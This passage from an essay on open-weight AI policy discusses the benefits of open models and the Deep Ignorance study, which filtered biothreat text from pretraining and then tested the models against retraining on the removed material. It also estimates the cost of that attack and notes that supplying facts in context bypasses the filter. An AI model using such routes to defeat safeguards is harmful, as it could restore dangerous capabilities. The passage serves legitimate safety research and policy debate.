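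Open models still have real benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an American company, and researchers in poorer countries can adapt one to their own languages. No supplier can raise the price or cut them off. *Beyond the Binary* infers large economic benefits from a study that found open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs, but it acknowledges that there are few studies of open models themselves.

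### Filtering the training data

Open models have also been valuable for safety research, as Leahy predicted. In the 2022 interview he praised David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University for changing one fact inside a language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The team needed the weights to do this, and one of the models it edited was EleutherAI's GPT-J. Someone who can only send questions to a company's server cannot examine the model's internals or check what the company says about it.

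The campaigners can answer that researchers could keep using the many models already published, and that most new small models would still be legal. But some dangerous abilities appear only in large models. Regulators could arrange for selected researchers to study closed weights, as long as the companies did not choose the researchers.

Open research has also produced one of the best responses to the campaigners' argument about safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. They tried to keep a model from learning the answers to questions about biological weapons, instead of teaching the finished model to refuse them.

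The team first searched the training text for words linked to biological threats. A program trained to recognise dangerous material then checked the documents containing those words and removed the ones it classified as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects.

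The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the material they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which the researchers call a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods.

The attack was still a cheap one. By the usual rule of thumb it took

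6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which a single H100 running at 40% efficiency can do in less than nine hours. A government or a well-funded terrorist group could afford far more, though it would also have to collect more of the right text. And the attacker may not need to retrain the model at all. When the researchers supplied the dangerous information along with the question, as a search engine might, the filtered models could use it.

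Filtering suits knowledge that is rare and easy to recognise. Hacking is harder to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming, and persuasion is harder because so much of it is ordinary conversation. A more capable model might also work out the missing facts. Filtering could make today's open models safer, but there is little reason to think it would contain a superintelligence.

Clause 13 of ControlAI's draft would require this kind of filtering, so *Deep Ignorance* supports one of the bill's precautions and shows how a developer might comply with it and still publish a model's weights. The bill has no exemption for safety research, so researchers who retrained a model on dangerous material to test the safeguard might be committing an offence. The small models in this study probably could not design a weapon "independently", but larger ones might. Each full training run in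 the study used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, enough that it would need approval and monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise in which developers release a model more openly the safer they have shown it to be. A model that resisted serious attempts to retrain it could be released to everyone, while a riskier one might go only to approved researchers. ControlAI could accept this for models well below superintelligence, since the licences it proposes also depend on proof of safety. The hardest decision would be how strong an attack a model must withstand before release, because anyone could try a stronger one afterwards.
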